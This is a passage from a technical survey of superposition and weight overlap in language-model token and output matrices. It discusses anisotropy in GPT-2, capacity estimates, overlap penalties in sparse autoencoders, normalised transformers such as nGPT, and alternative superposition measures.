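The assumption that the cosines cancel can also fail. If their average is c̄ instead of zero, expanding the logarithm to second order gives

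ln n − s(1 − c̄) + ½s²(q − c̄²).

The variance of the cosines is q − c̄², where q is the mean squared overlap and c̄ is the average cosine. The second-order term depends on this variance, while a positive average increases the loss in a different way, by reducing the difference between the correct score and the others. The mean squared overlap is therefore a good substitute for the variance only if the average cosine is near zero, which is not the case in GPT-2.

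### A direction shared by the rows

Luisto computed the cosines between all pairs of rows in several models. The mean squared overlap equals the square of the mean cosine plus the square of the standard deviation.

| | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 768 | 1,024 |
| Mean cosine | 0.270 | 0.309 |
| Standard deviation of the cosines | 0.054 | 0.047 |
| Mean squared overlap | 0.076 | 0.098 |
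| Value for random rows (1/m) | 0.0013 | 0.0010 |
| Variance of the cosines | 0.0029 | 0.0022 |

The mean squared overlap is 58 times the random value in the small model and 100 times in the medium one. The overlap itself is also higher in the medium model, even though that model is wider. But the variance is 23% lower in the medium model, close to the 25% drop expected from 1/m scaling.

A direction shared by all the rows explains most of the excess. Suppose that every row has a squared cosine of a with one direction, on the same side of it, and is otherwise random. The cosine of two rows is then a plus a random part, and the mean squared overlap is

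q ≈ a² + (1 − a)²/(m − 1).

In the earlier example, a shared component with a = 0.1 raised the mean to 0.011. For a = 0.27 and m = 768, the formula gives 0.074, close to the 0.076 measured for GPT-2 small. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that the rows of GPT-2 small's output matrix have an average cosine of 0.518 with their mean vector. The square of 0.518 is 0.27, which provides a separate check on the value of a.

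These figures are hard to reconcile with a 1/m trend that includes GPT-2. Scaling the rows to length 1 does not remove a direction they share. The results would agree better if the plotted overlaps excluded this shared direction, because the remaining spread shrinks as width increases.

Researchers call this uneven use of directions anisotropy. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) summarises research which found that token vectors are spread almost evenly around their own centre, but that this centre has moved away from the origin. Earlier researchers thought that the vectors occupied a narrow cone. Stollenwerk and colleagues attribute the shift to Adam, the optimiser that developers commonly use to train language models.

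The average row of the output matrix drifts during training because of how Adam scales its updates. For one prediction, the gradient of the loss with respect to row j is (p_j − 1)h if token j is correct and p_j·h otherwise, where p_j is the predicted probability of token j and h is the final hidden state. The probabilities add up to 1, so the gradients of all the rows add up to zero, and plain gradient descent would leave the average row where it started. Adam divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's usual size, which it keeps separately for every entry of the matrix. Rare tokens usually have small gradients, so this division enlarges their updates compared with those of frequent tokens, and the updates no longer cancel.

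This drift cancels in the output softmax. Stollenwerk and colleagues add that subtracting the average row after each training step also leaves the gradients for the rest of the model unchanged. Almost all of GPT-2 small's mean squared overlap therefore comes from a component that does not affect how the output matrix ranks tokens.

Subtracting the average row may not remove every effect of token frequency. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) cites earlier work on word vectors in which a few directions besides the mean also encoded frequency more than meaning. A rare token is seldom the correct next token, so most of its updates push its row away from hidden states that should predict other tokens. Rare tokens can therefore have similar rows because the model has had few opportunities to learn what distinguishes them.

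The problem also occurs in newer models. *Kronecker Embeddings* compares six recent large models and finds that gpt-oss-120b is about 60 times more anisotropic than the next most anisotropic one.

### Two classes of models

Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, measured the cosines between input vectors in dozens of open-weight models. He summarised each model by

ε = μ + 2σ,

where μ is the mean cosine and σ the standard deviation. Pairs of tokens with a cosine above ε are supposed to be related in form or meaning, while the similarity of pairs below it is supposed to be incidental. Guha calls this threshold a heuristic.

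The models fell into two classes. One had ε above 0.2 and mean cosines well above zero, typically between 0.1 and 0.9. The other had ε below about 0.1 and cosines clustered around zero. Smaller models were more common in the first class. For example, the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters had ε of 0.36, 0.26 and 0.21, while those with 7 to 72 billion had ε between 0.05 and 0.08.

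Guha does not list the mean squared overlap q, but ε gives a lower bound on it. Since ε = μ + 2σ and q = μ² + σ², the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives ε² ≤ 5q, so q is at least ε²/5. For random rows, μ = 0 and σ = 1/√m, so ε = 2/√m.

| Model | Width | ε | ε for random rows | Lower limit on q, as a multiple of 1/m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 3,072 | 0.999 | 0.036 | 613 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2,880 | 0.230 | 0.037 | 30 |
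| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,048 | 0.210 | 0.044 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3,584 | 0.075 | 0.033 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.055 | 0.031 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 0.044 | 0.022 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.048 | 0.016 | 7.6 |

The value for random rows is 1, but they would score 0.8 in the last column because it gives only a lower limit. All the models in the table are above 1, including those whose vectors Guha describes as nearly orthogonal.

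Guha found that ε tends to fall with width in the second class, and suggests that larger models tend towards tighter orthogonality. But ε also falls with width for random rows, so this comparison has the same weakness as the 1/m trend. In the Llama 3.1 family, ε is 1.8 times the random value at 8 billion parameters and 3.1 times at 405 billion, so the largest of the three models has the least orthogonal vectors relative to random ones.

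#### Tied and untied matrices

Most of the models in the high class use the same matrix for input and output. *Probability Signature* (2025) notes that Qwen2.5-3B shares one matrix in this way, so the limit in the table also applies to its output matrix. Qwen2.5-3B is therefore far above the 1/m line, like GPT-2.

The shared direction probably explains much of the division between the classes. In the account that Stollenwerk and colleagues describe, the shift originates in the output vectors. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* shows that the output objective dominates when one matrix serves as both input and output. A tied input matrix would then inherit the shift, which a separate input matrix could avoid. This cannot explain the whole division, because Guha found a few tied models in the low class and some untied ones in the high class.

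Guha interprets a high ε as a sign that a model does not use superposition at the level of its token vectors, but GPT-2 small appears to be a counterexample. It has 50,257 token vectors in 768 dimensions, and its ε of 0.38 would put it in the high class. If every row contains the same share of the common direction, removing that direction would lower ε to about 0.15. Most of the original value would therefore come from the common direction, though 0.15 is still twice the random value.

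In untied models, measurements of the input matrix do not reliably apply to the output matrix. Guha compared the input and output vectors of the same token in several such models and found them largely orthogonal. The distribution of cosines within the input matrix also differed noticeably from the distribution within the output matrix. A low ε for the input matrix of Llama 3.1 therefore does not show that the rows of the model's output matrix overlap little.

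### Tokens as stand-ins for features

Even without a shared direction, the overlap between tokens would differ from the overlap between features, because one feature can affect many tokens. For instance, if the hidden state encodes that the next word is probably a plural noun, the scores of thousands of tokens should rise together, so their rows need a common component. In a row-by-row measurement, this component looks like interference between thousands of features, although the model is using one feature as intended.

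Guha reports that tokens such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats" form tight clusters, and that some tokens are the nearest neighbour of more than ten others. Words such as "cat" and "dog" are less similar. He speculates that this is because each separately points partly towards a common direction for animals.

Such clusters raise the mean squared overlap slightly. Suppose that each of GPT-2 small's 50,257 rows has a cosine of 0.6 with ten other rows, and that all other pairs are random. The ten similar rows add about 10 × 0.36/50,256 = 0.00007 to the mean. This is 5% of the random value of 0.0013, but more than three times the difference between a random arrangement and the best possible one. A model that represents word families well would therefore appear to pack its tokens worse than a random arrangement does.

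Token overlap can also miss interference between features that have no row of their own in the output matrix, such as the topic of a conversation or the author's mood. Guha hypothesizes that token vectors and features are subject to similar constraints because they share the same space, so the angles between token vectors indicate how much features can overlap in a model. Testing this would require measuring feature directions in the intermediate layers.

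### Estimates of how many directions fit

Guha uses ε to estimate a model's *representational capacity*, an upper limit on the number of nearly orthogonal directions available to it. He starts from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result about random projections, which leads to a limit of the form

k ≤ exp(mε²/C),

where k is the number of directions, ε is the largest cosine allowed between any two of them and C is a constant. For Llama 2 7B, with m = 4,096 and ε = 0.0645, this gives 8 directions with the best proven constant and 277 with a constant that he fitted to random vectors. The model has 32,000 tokens.

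Guha concludes that training packs vectors far more efficiently than chance, but his comparison uses ε in two different senses. In the formula, ε is the *largest* cosine in a set, while for Llama it is the mean plus two standard deviations, which many pairs exceed. Random rows of the same width have μ + 2σ = 0.031, less than half of Llama's value. With that number and the fitted constant, the formula gives about 4 directions, however many random vectors there are. The gap between 277 and 32,000 therefore doesn't show that Llama's vectors are better packed than random ones.

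His experiment with artificial vectors does show what optimisation can achieve. He started from random vectors and minimised the sum of a high power of their cosines, between the 40th and the 60th, so that the largest cosines dominated. The tests covered widths from 32 to 4,096 and sets of 2,000 to 32,000 vectors. The results fitted

ε = √(C ln(k/m)/m), with C ≈ 1.29,

with an average error of about 8%. For 32,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the largest cosine is about 0.025 after optimisation and 0.088 for random vectors. The mean squared overlap could fall by at most 13%, so it would reveal little of this improvement.

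Guha uses a more flexible version of this formula to estimate that Llama 2 7B has room for about 40 million directions. The simpler version gives 2.2 billion for the same model, although both versions fit his data well. He warns that the absolute numbers are unreliable because the estimate grows exponentially with ε², and recommends using them only to compare models.

Such comparisons are also difficult to interpret. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B have the same width, but their ε values are 0.100 and 0.044, which give estimated capacities of 8 × 10¹⁵ and 4 × 10⁷ directions. The older model's estimate is nearly 200 million times larger only because its token vectors overlap more. The formula treats all observed overlap as overlap that the model can tolerate, so overlap from a shared direction or poorly trained rows would also raise the estimate.

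A calculation with random directions avoids this problem because it does not infer a tolerance from the weights. Among 100,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, a typical direction has an absolute cosine of about 0.16 with its nearest neighbour, counting opposite directions as close. Among 10 trillion random directions in 8,192 dimensions, the width of Llama 3.1 70B, that cosine is about 0.08. The second set has 100 million times as many directions but less overlap, both between nearest neighbours and on average. Low overlap in a wide model is therefore compatible with a very large number of features.

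The number of features active at the same time is a tighter constraint than the number stored. With 20 active features, the typical cross-talk is 16% of an active feature's size in 768 dimensions and 5% in 8,192. These percentages are the same whether the model stores 100,000 features or 10 trillion, although storing more features gives rare large errors more chances to occur.

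## Training experiments that change overlap

If overlapping vectors interfere, reducing their overlap during training should lower a model's loss, or at least make it easier to change one feature without disturbing others. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that language models may improve if training encourages more superposition. Most experiments relevant to these predictions changed the vectors' lengths as well as their angles, and length can affect training by itself.

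### Penalising overlap in a sparse autoencoder

Miller and colleagues inserted a sparse autoencoder after layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 26 layers, so that all information had to pass through it. The autoencoder had 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions and kept the 20 strongest at each position. They trained it to minimise

‖ĥ − h‖/‖h‖ + λ Σ_{i<j} (w_i · w_j)²,

where ĥ is the reconstruction of the activation vector h, and the w_i are the feature vectors. The second term is the raw score with each pair counted once. To save computation, they calculated it at each step for a random sample of 1,024 features.

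Miller and colleagues trained four versions of a pretrained autoencoder, with λ set to 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, each for one pass through MetaMathQA, a collection of maths questions with worked answers. They then froze the feature vectors and fine-tuned the language model around them.

For 1,024 random unit vectors in 2,304 dimensions, the sum of squared overlaps is about 227. The penalty would add 0.023 to the loss at λ = 10⁻⁴ but only 0.0002 at λ = 10⁻⁶, so at the weakest setting it could have little influence compared with the reconstruction error.

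The sum of squared overlaps fell steadily as λ rose. Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, did not change significantly. Miller and colleagues do not report reconstruction error separately, so the accuracy result shows that the fine-tuned model could still solve the problems, but not how well the autoencoder preserved the original activations. At λ = 10⁻⁴, the autoencoder used about two thirds as many features as without the penalty.

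#### Swapping names

To test whether interventions became more isolated, Miller and colleagues found 12 features that each represented a man's first name. They switched off the feature for the name in a problem and added the feature for another name with a strength of 200. They tried every pair of names in 30 problems, for a total of 3,960 cases. The new name appeared in the answer 62.2% of the time without the penalty and 74.9% at λ = 10⁻⁴, while accuracy stayed about the same.

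Two other measures compared the answers before and after the swap. Text similarity is the share of the original answer's tokens that recur in the same order in the new answer. Feature divergence measures how much the mix of active features changed. A clean intervention should have high similarity and low divergence. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with animals and places.

| λ | Names: similarity | Names: divergence | Animals: similarity | Animals: divergence | Places: similarity | Places: divergence |
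|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 | 0.761 | 0.259 | 0.898 | 0.236 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.746 | 0.254 | 0.793 | 0.243 | 0.894 | 0.246 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.730 | 0.235 | 0.797 | 0.229 | 0.871 | 0.251 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.773 | 0.214 | 0.819 | 0.246 | 0.894 | 0.182 |

For names, the strongest penalty gave slightly better results than no penalty on both measures, but the two weaker penalties gave worse results, even though they also reduced overlap. For animals, similarity improved at every step. For places, only the strongest penalty reduced divergence. Lower overlap went with more successful name swaps but did not consistently predict how much else changed.

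A smaller experiment with Llama 3.2 1B gave similar results. Stronger penalties made the new name more likely to appear, and the two strongest made the old name less likely to remain. In both models, the swaps changed only who a problem was about. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test interventions on features that affect the calculation.

The error bars come from resampling the test cases. Each setting had only one autoencoder, so they do not measure how much the results would vary between training runs. The swaps may also have been cleaner because the number of features in use fell, leaving fewer to interfere.

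#### The penalty also shortens vectors

The penalty uses raw inner products, so the optimiser can reduce it without changing any angle. If P is the penalty before multiplying by λ, its rate of change as w_i grows along its own direction is

w_i · ∂P/∂w_i = 2 Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j)².

This is positive whenever w_i overlaps with any other vector, so the penalty pushes w_i to shrink. Halving every vector reduces the penalty to one sixteenth, and the autoencoder can keep the same reconstruction by doubling the feature strengths. A lower penalty therefore does not prove that the angles are wider unless something else holds the lengths fixed.

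Shorter vectors would also weaken the intervention, because adding a feature with strength 200 would then move the activation less. Miller and colleagues partly address this by repeating the name swaps at strengths of 100, 150 and 300, with similar results.

### Kim's Ψ experiments

One can also steer the vectors towards an ideal arrangement rather than penalise overlap directly. *The Ψ Paradox in Extreme Superposition* (Kim, ICLR 2026 workshop) tested the proposal that a language model's token vectors should approach an equiangular tight frame. The score Ψ(W) measures how close they come, and its supposed ideal value is 1.

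Minimising weight overlap does not guarantee an equiangular tight frame, which also needs equal absolute cosines between all pairs of vectors. In a very narrow model, such a frame may not exist. For example, 50 real vectors in 8 dimensions cannot form one, because the maximum in 8 dimensions is 36.

Kim trained small GPT-style models on TinyShakespeare, a short collection of Shakespeare's text. The models had far more token vectors than dimensions. A method called Adaptive Superposition Control monitored Ψ during training and adjusted the regularisation strength in response. This lowered perplexity on held-out text, meaning the models predicted it better. Ψ rose but remained far from 1.

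Scaling the token vectors to length 1 gave most of the same improvement without a Ψ target or extra parameters. Kim concludes that the gains probably came mainly from reducing variation in the vectors' lengths, and that Ψ does not reliably explain them.

The comparison does not fully separate the effect of length from that of angle, because fixing the lengths also raised Ψ. Fixing the lengths changes how far the same gradients turn the vectors, so the angles at the end of training can also differ. The models improved without reaching an equiangular frame, but a smaller change in the angles may still have helped.

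It is also uncertain how far the result applies to larger models. TinyShakespeare has only about a million characters, so a model trained on it repeatedly can start to memorise it. Constraining the vectors may then improve predictions by limiting memorisation, which is less of a concern when a model sees most of its training text only once. Row lengths may also vary less in larger models. In GPT-2 small, half of the rows have lengths within about 7% of the average, so length scaling has less to correct. Kim notes that the results depend on the choice of metric and may be sensitive to training settings.

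### nGPT and unit-length vectors

Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) tested length normalisation on much larger models in *nGPT*. They introduced a transformer that keeps its token vectors, its hidden states and the vectors in its weight matrices at length 1. They trained models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. With contexts of 4,000 tokens, the 1-billion-parameter nGPT needed 20,000 steps to match the loss of an ordinary transformer after 200,000. Each step took 80% longer, so training was about 5.6 times faster. The reduction in steps was about fourfold for contexts of 1,000 tokens and twentyfold for 8,000.

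Liu and colleagues cite nGPT as possible evidence that encouraging superposition helps, because they expect unit-length vectors to promote it. In their toy model, pulling rows towards length 1 made the network store features it would otherwise have dropped. They suggest that optimisers that work well without weight decay may also benefit from encouraging superposition. But they caution that such changes may lower the loss by a constant factor without making it fall faster with width.

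#### Where the length goes

The argument is weaker for the output matrix of a language model, where the rows already have clearly non-zero lengths. nGPT also gives each token a learned scale s_i, so that its score is

s_i (ŵ_i · ĥ),

where ŵ_i and ĥ now both have length 1. The model needs this scale because the inner product lies between −1 and 1. Without it, no token in a vocabulary of 50,257 could have a probability above 0.015%.

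Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026), in *Training nGPT*, point out that nGPT's per-token scales serve the same purpose as row length in an ordinary transformer. Any output matrix can be rewritten as unit-length rows with separate scales, without changing its scores or the angles between its rows. nGPT can also effectively drop a token by setting its scale close to zero. Unit-length rows therefore do not force more superposition in the output matrix.

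Fixing the length of the vectors changes how training moves them. A step of length 0.01 at right angles to a vector turns it by about 0.57° if the vector has length 1, but by only 0.14° if it has length 4. When the length is fixed, how far a step turns a vector therefore depends more directly on the learning rate.

Length affects the other layers too, because backpropagation multiplies the gradient for each token's score by that token's scale, s_i. In an nGPT with 8 billion parameters, the average scale grew roughly with the logarithm of training time, which increased the gradients reaching every earlier layer. Loshchilov and Ginsburg removed this effect by dividing the scales by their average in the backward pass, which did not noticeably harm performance in preliminary experiments.

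#### Which changes helped

In their main experiments, Loshchilov and Ginsburg compared normalised and ordinary versions of six models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. The normalised versions had 2.6–3.4% lower validation loss. The largest matched its ordinary counterpart after about half as many training tokens, with about 6% overhead. The reduction in loss was 3.4% for the smallest model and 3.0% for the largest, and it did not grow steadily with model size. This fits the possibility that normalisation does not change how quickly loss falls with width, although the models also differed in depth and amount of training text.

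The two versions also differed in their optimiser, learning-rate schedule and weight decay. Changing one optimiser setting within nGPT saved 15–20% of the training tokens. Loshchilov and Ginsburg left a full comparison of the components for later work. The original nGPT also differs from an ordinary transformer in more than vector length. For example, *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) notes that nGPT normalises the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks instead of their inputs.

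A smaller study gives some idea of the contributions. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) compares variants of a model with 0.5 billion parameters after training on 10 billion tokens:

| Variant | Improvement over the starting model |
|---|---|
| Normalised queries and keys only | 2.1% |
| nGPT | 3.0% |
| nGPT with upper limits on weight lengths instead of fixed lengths | 3.4% |
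| Further simplified version, anGPT | 3.8% |

Normalising only the queries and keys, the vectors whose comparison determines which earlier positions attention uses, gave about 70% of nGPT's improvement without constraining the token vectors. Capping the lengths of weight vectors also worked better than fixing those lengths. Neither result suggests that unit-length token vectors were the main source of the gain.

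*SimpleGPT* (2026) uses a different normalisation method, which allows much higher learning rates without instability even though it is not applied to the embedding and output layers. Normalisation can therefore make training easier without acting directly on the vectors researchers usually use to compute weight overlap.

### Angles when length is fixed

Unit-length vectors can still spread out or cluster. *Spherical Brownian Diffusion for Language Modeling* (2026) describes a model that represents tokens as points on a sphere and generates text by removing noise. In a 128-dimensional test, the participation ratio of the centred token vectors fell from 127.0 at 5,000 training steps to 73.2 at 100,000. For unit vectors with an average near zero, this corresponds to a rise in mean squared overlap from about 0.008 to 0.014.

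The vectors became less evenly spread and overlapped more as they came to reflect similarities between tokens, even though their lengths were fixed. Over this period, the share of tokens whose nearest neighbour was also among their ten nearest neighbours in GPT-2 rose from 0.8% to 21.1%. A penalty that keeps all tokens far apart might remove some of this structure.

Other studies have looked at spreading the vectors that a model computes for text, rather than the fixed rows of its output matrix. *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (2025) finds that a larger average cosine distance between final hidden vectors tends to accompany lower perplexity. But hidden vectors can spread out without any change in the output rows, so this result does not show that reducing weight overlap would help.

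Training embeddings directly to spread apart has had modest benefits. *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models* (2026) compares a loss term that spreads embeddings apart with a control that adds noise to them. The spreading term had the higher average benchmark score in all three comparisons, with 35.61 versus 35.15, 39.35 versus 38.16, and 47.45 versus 46.17. The noise control makes it less likely that any disturbance of the embeddings would have worked as well, but benchmark averages do not show whether reduced interference caused the gains.

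Training settings can also change both geometry and performance. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) trained 108 models, varying model size, the number of training tokens and training settings. It measured the effective rank of the output matrix, which, like the participation ratio, describes how many dimensions the rows use. The best models often, but not always, had a high effective rank. Batch size and weight decay strongly affected the rank, and none of the other geometric measures reliably predicted performance on downstream tasks. Researchers who change weight decay to alter overlap therefore cannot attribute a change in performance to overlap alone.

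### Testing length and angle separately

A clean test would write every output row as s_i ŵ_i, where ŵ_i has length 1, and train four versions of the same model:

| | No overlap penalty | Penalty on the overlap of the ŵ_i |
|---|---|---|
| One scale shared by all tokens | baseline | effect of angle |
| A separate learned scale for each token | effect of length | effect of both |

The penalty should use the unit vectors, so that shortening a row cannot reduce the penalty. The experimenter should also rescale each ŵ_i to length 1 after every step. Otherwise, a step of 0.1 at right angles to a unit vector increases its length to 1.005, and many such steps would gradually slow its rotation. Each version needs its own tuned learning rate and several random starting points, and all versions should use the same architecture and training data.

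The penalty should also ignore the average row. Otherwise the optimiser could achieve most of the reduction by removing a shared direction that has no effect on the probabilities. Training some versions to increase overlap would help, because overlap can fall only slightly below the random value.

An even stricter comparison would shuffle the rows of a trained output matrix among the tokens, freeze the matrix and train a new model around it. Shuffling changes which tokens have similar vectors but leaves every vector's length and the total weight overlap unchanged. If the new model had a higher loss than one trained around the frozen, unshuffled matrix, the amount of overlap could not explain the difference. Repeating the comparison at several widths would show whether the arrangement changes how fast loss falls with width or only the level of the loss.

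## Comparison with other measures of superposition

Weight overlap reduces a whole set of vectors to a single number. Other measures keep some of the information that weight overlap discards, though most of them need more than the weights. Three arrangements of five unit vectors in three dimensions show how the measures differ:

- The *games set* is the example from Ivanov and colleagues described earlier. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" are 120° apart in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along the remaining axis.
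- The *copied-coin set* is the same, except that "tails" points in the same direction as "heads".
- In the *umbrella set*, the vectors are spaced evenly around an axis like the ribs of an umbrella, each at 63.4° to the handle. Every pair has a cosine of 0.447 or −0.447.

Weight overlap is 3.5 for the games and copied-coin sets and 4 for the umbrella set. The lowest possible value is 3.33.

### Largest overlap

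The simplest alternative is the largest absolute cosine between any two vectors,

μ = max_{i≠j} |ŵ_i · ŵ_j|,

which researchers in signal processing call mutual coherence. David Donoho and Xiaoming Huo first studied it in the late 1990s. It is 1 for the games and copied-coin sets and 0.447 for the umbrella set, so it ranks the umbrella set as the best of the three, while weight overlap ranks it as the worst.

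Which ranking is more useful depends on whether the features can be negative, as it did for the opposite pairs and the fan. If they can, a decoder can't always tell the two coin features in the games set apart, but it can always identify a single active feature in the umbrella, because the umbrella's vectors lie on five different lines. If the features are never negative, a ReLU readout of the games set is exact whenever only one feature is active, so the largest overlap is misleading.

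The largest overlap also describes only the worst pair. Joel Tropp extended it to groups with the Babel function, the largest total absolute cosine between one vector and any K others. Under a tied linear readout, this total is the most cross-talk that K other features with values between −1 and 1 can cause. For the games set it is 1 for every K, because "heads" overlaps only with "tails", and "rock" has a cosine of −1/2 with just two vectors. For the umbrella set it is 0.447K, which is 0.89 for two other features and 1.79 for four. The umbrella set therefore has lower worst-case cross-talk when one or two features interfere, and the games set does when three or four interfere.

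For large matrices, the largest overlap can show an efficient arrangement that the mean does not show, as in Guha's experiment with optimised vectors. But a single pair of near-duplicate tokens raises the largest overlap almost to 1. It also takes more computation than weight overlap, because finding it exactly generally means comparing pairs of rows, whereas weight overlap needs only the m × m matrix WᵀW.

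### Effective rank and Welch-normalised overlap

Effective rank, like the participation ratio, estimates how many dimensions the vectors use. Pertl and colleagues calculate it from the singular values s_k of W, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of WᵀW:

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k),  p_k = s_k/Σs.

The *superposition index* is the number of features divided by the effective rank, or the number of features per effective dimension. The effective rank is 2.99 for the games set and 2.96 for the umbrella set, giving indices of 1.67 and 1.69.

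The participation ratio squares the eigenvalues, so one large eigenvalue affects it much more than it affects effective rank. GPT-2 small's measured mean squared overlap of 0.076 corresponds to a participation ratio of about 13 out of 768. If a shared direction accounts for 27% of each row's squared length, as the earlier estimate implies, and the rest is spread evenly over the other 767 dimensions, the effective rank would be about 738. The shared direction makes the participation ratio low even though the rows also use nearly all the other dimensions, which the effective rank reflects.

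The Welch-normalised overlap, where 0 is optimal and 1 is random, is 0.05 for the games set and 0.20 for the umbrella set. Before calculating it, Pertl and colleagues restrict the vectors to the dimensions they effectively use, rounding the effective rank up to a whole number. The games set would therefore still score 0.05 if it lay in a ten-dimensional space, even though five vectors in ten dimensions could all be perpendicular.

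Both measures were tested on networks that classify graphs. In one task, networks with 16 dimensions had to detect triangles, squares, pentagons and hexagons, so each shape could have had its own dimension. Many trained networks, including some with perfect accuracy, still had a superposition index above 1 and more overlap than random vectors. In one architecture, 87.8% of training runs had at least one pair of shape features with an absolute cosine above 0.9 before the network combined information across the graph.

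Overlap can therefore be high even without a shortage of dimensions. Pertl and colleagues attribute the overlap in these networks partly to how information travels along a graph's edges, which makes detectors for cycles of similar length reuse the same signals.

Pertl and colleagues added the Welch-normalised overlap because effective rank does not describe the angles between vectors. But for fixed n and number of dimensions, the normalised overlap is only a rescaled weight overlap. It is 0.05 for both the copied-coin set and the games set, even though "heads" and "tails" are indistinguishable in the copied-coin set.

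### Which features share a subspace

Ivanov and colleagues keep the eigenvalues separate and ask how much of each feature belongs to each one. They call WᵀW the frame operator. If P_e projects a vector onto the directions belonging to eigenvalue λ_e, the share of feature i in that eigenspace is

p_{i,e} = |P_e w_i|²/|w_i|².

In the games set, the three hand-game features lie entirely in the plane with eigenvalue 1.5 and the coin features lie on the axis with eigenvalue 2, so the two groups do not interfere. Each umbrella vector has a share of 0.2 along the handle, where the eigenvalue is 1, and 0.8 in the plane perpendicular to it, where the eigenvalue is 2.

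These shares also give each feature's capacity, which is |w_i|² divided by the average of the eigenvalues, weighted by the shares. In the games set, the capacities are 2/3 and 1/2, and they add up to 3. In the umbrella set, they are all 1/1.8 = 0.56, and they add up to 2.78. Ivanov and colleagues prove that the capacities add up to m only if each feature lies within a single eigenspace. The features in each eigenspace then form a tight frame.

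They checked the total in 3,200 toy models with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions. It was close to m, with small departures when features were very sparse. They verified this only in toy models, so a language model's features may be spread over many eigenspaces, as the umbrella's features are spread over two.

Features in the same eigenspace can interfere, but they do not have to. For example, adding a second coin on a fourth axis would create another eigenvalue of 2, so the two coins would share a two-dimensional eigenspace without interfering with each other. The frame operator is also identical for the games and copied-coin sets, because reversing a vector does not change the operator, but the individual entries of G distinguish the two sets.

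All the geometric measures so far also depend on how one measures angles in the hidden space. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) describes work by Park and colleagues that *whitens* the output vectors, which means rescaling the hidden directions until the rows have equal total strength in each. Applying the inverse change to h keeps every w_i · h the same. Whitening the umbrella set and scaling its vectors back to length 1 lowers weight overlap from 4 to 3.33, the lowest possible value. Two output layers that give identical scores can therefore have different weight overlap.

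### Counting features by length

The norm-based count, ‖W‖²_F/m, uses only the lengths of the vectors. It is the inverse of the number of dimensions per feature that Elhage and colleagues calculated for toy models where all features were equally important. It equals 5/3 for the games, umbrella and copied-coin sets, and falls to 4/3 if the network drops "tails".

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* uses this count to study adversarial training, in which a network also learns from inputs altered to increase its error. The toy networks had 100 features and 20 dimensions. Adversarial training lowered the count at all four levels of sparsity tested, because the networks dropped more features.

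A further test used 30 strong features, with values multiplied by 6, and 70 weak ones, with values multiplied by 0.2. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features every time, while the ordinary networks dropped none at the two highest levels of sparsity. A count of represented features was suitable for this question.

The paper uses another measure for interference, the sum of each feature's *signed* cosines with the others. In the first experiment, the retained features had sums close to −1. Every feature in the games set also has a sum of −1, while the coins in the copied-coin set have 1, so this measure distinguishes signs that help a ReLU readout from signs that harm it. But every umbrella vector has a sum of 0, because its two positive and two negative cosines cancel, so the measure can't distinguish these vectors from five perpendicular ones, whose sums are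 also 0.

The norm count is unreliable when useful vectors have lengths other than 1. For example, if two features always have equal values and share one dimension, their vectors each have length 0.71, so together they count as one feature. In what Prieto and colleagues call linear superposition, a linear autoencoder that uses all m dimensions has a norm count of exactly one feature per dimension, however many correlated features it recovers.

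In a language model, the scale of the rows is a bigger problem. The rows in GPT-2 small have an average length of 3.96, which would give more than 1,000 features per dimension, although the matrix has only 65 rows per dimension.

### Counting features by use

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, instead count features from their activations. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer and calculate each feature's share p_i of the total activation strength over many inputs. The effective number of features is

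F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i),

and F/m is their measure of superposition. If one knows the five features of the games set and all are used equally, F is 5 and the measure is 1.67. If "rock", "paper" and "scissors" each account for 30% of the activation strength and the coin features for 5% each, F falls to 3.99 and the measure to 1.33. Weight overlap is 3.5 in both cases.

F is effectively a count of features that gives less weight to rare and weak ones. Bereska and colleagues describe it as the minimum number of neurons needed to encode the features without interference, but this is not literally true in the second case, because four neurons cannot represent five independent features in perpendicular directions.

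The formula contains no angles, but angles can affect which features the autoencoder finds. In the copied-coin set, even a perfect autoencoder would find only one coin direction. If the original features were used equally, the autoencoder's four features would have shares of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, giving F/m = 1.26 instead of 1.67.

#### The test on toy models

Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy models, each with 20 features and 5 dimensions, with sparsity from 0.001 to 0.999. They collected 10,000 activation vectors from each model and trained a sparse autoencoder with 40 features on them. They took the reference values from the toy models' weights.

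| | Correlation when applied to the true weights | Result when applied to the sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy-based count | 0.99 | correlation of 0.94 with the reference values |
| Norm-based count | 0.99 | values of 0.1–0.7 instead of 1–4 |

The norm-based count failed because the sparsity penalty on the autoencoder's activations also changes the lengths of its weight vectors. A measure can therefore work on the true feature vectors but fail on estimated ones. This comparison did not test whether the entropy-based count measures recoverability, because the reference values did not depend on how well a decoder recovered the features.

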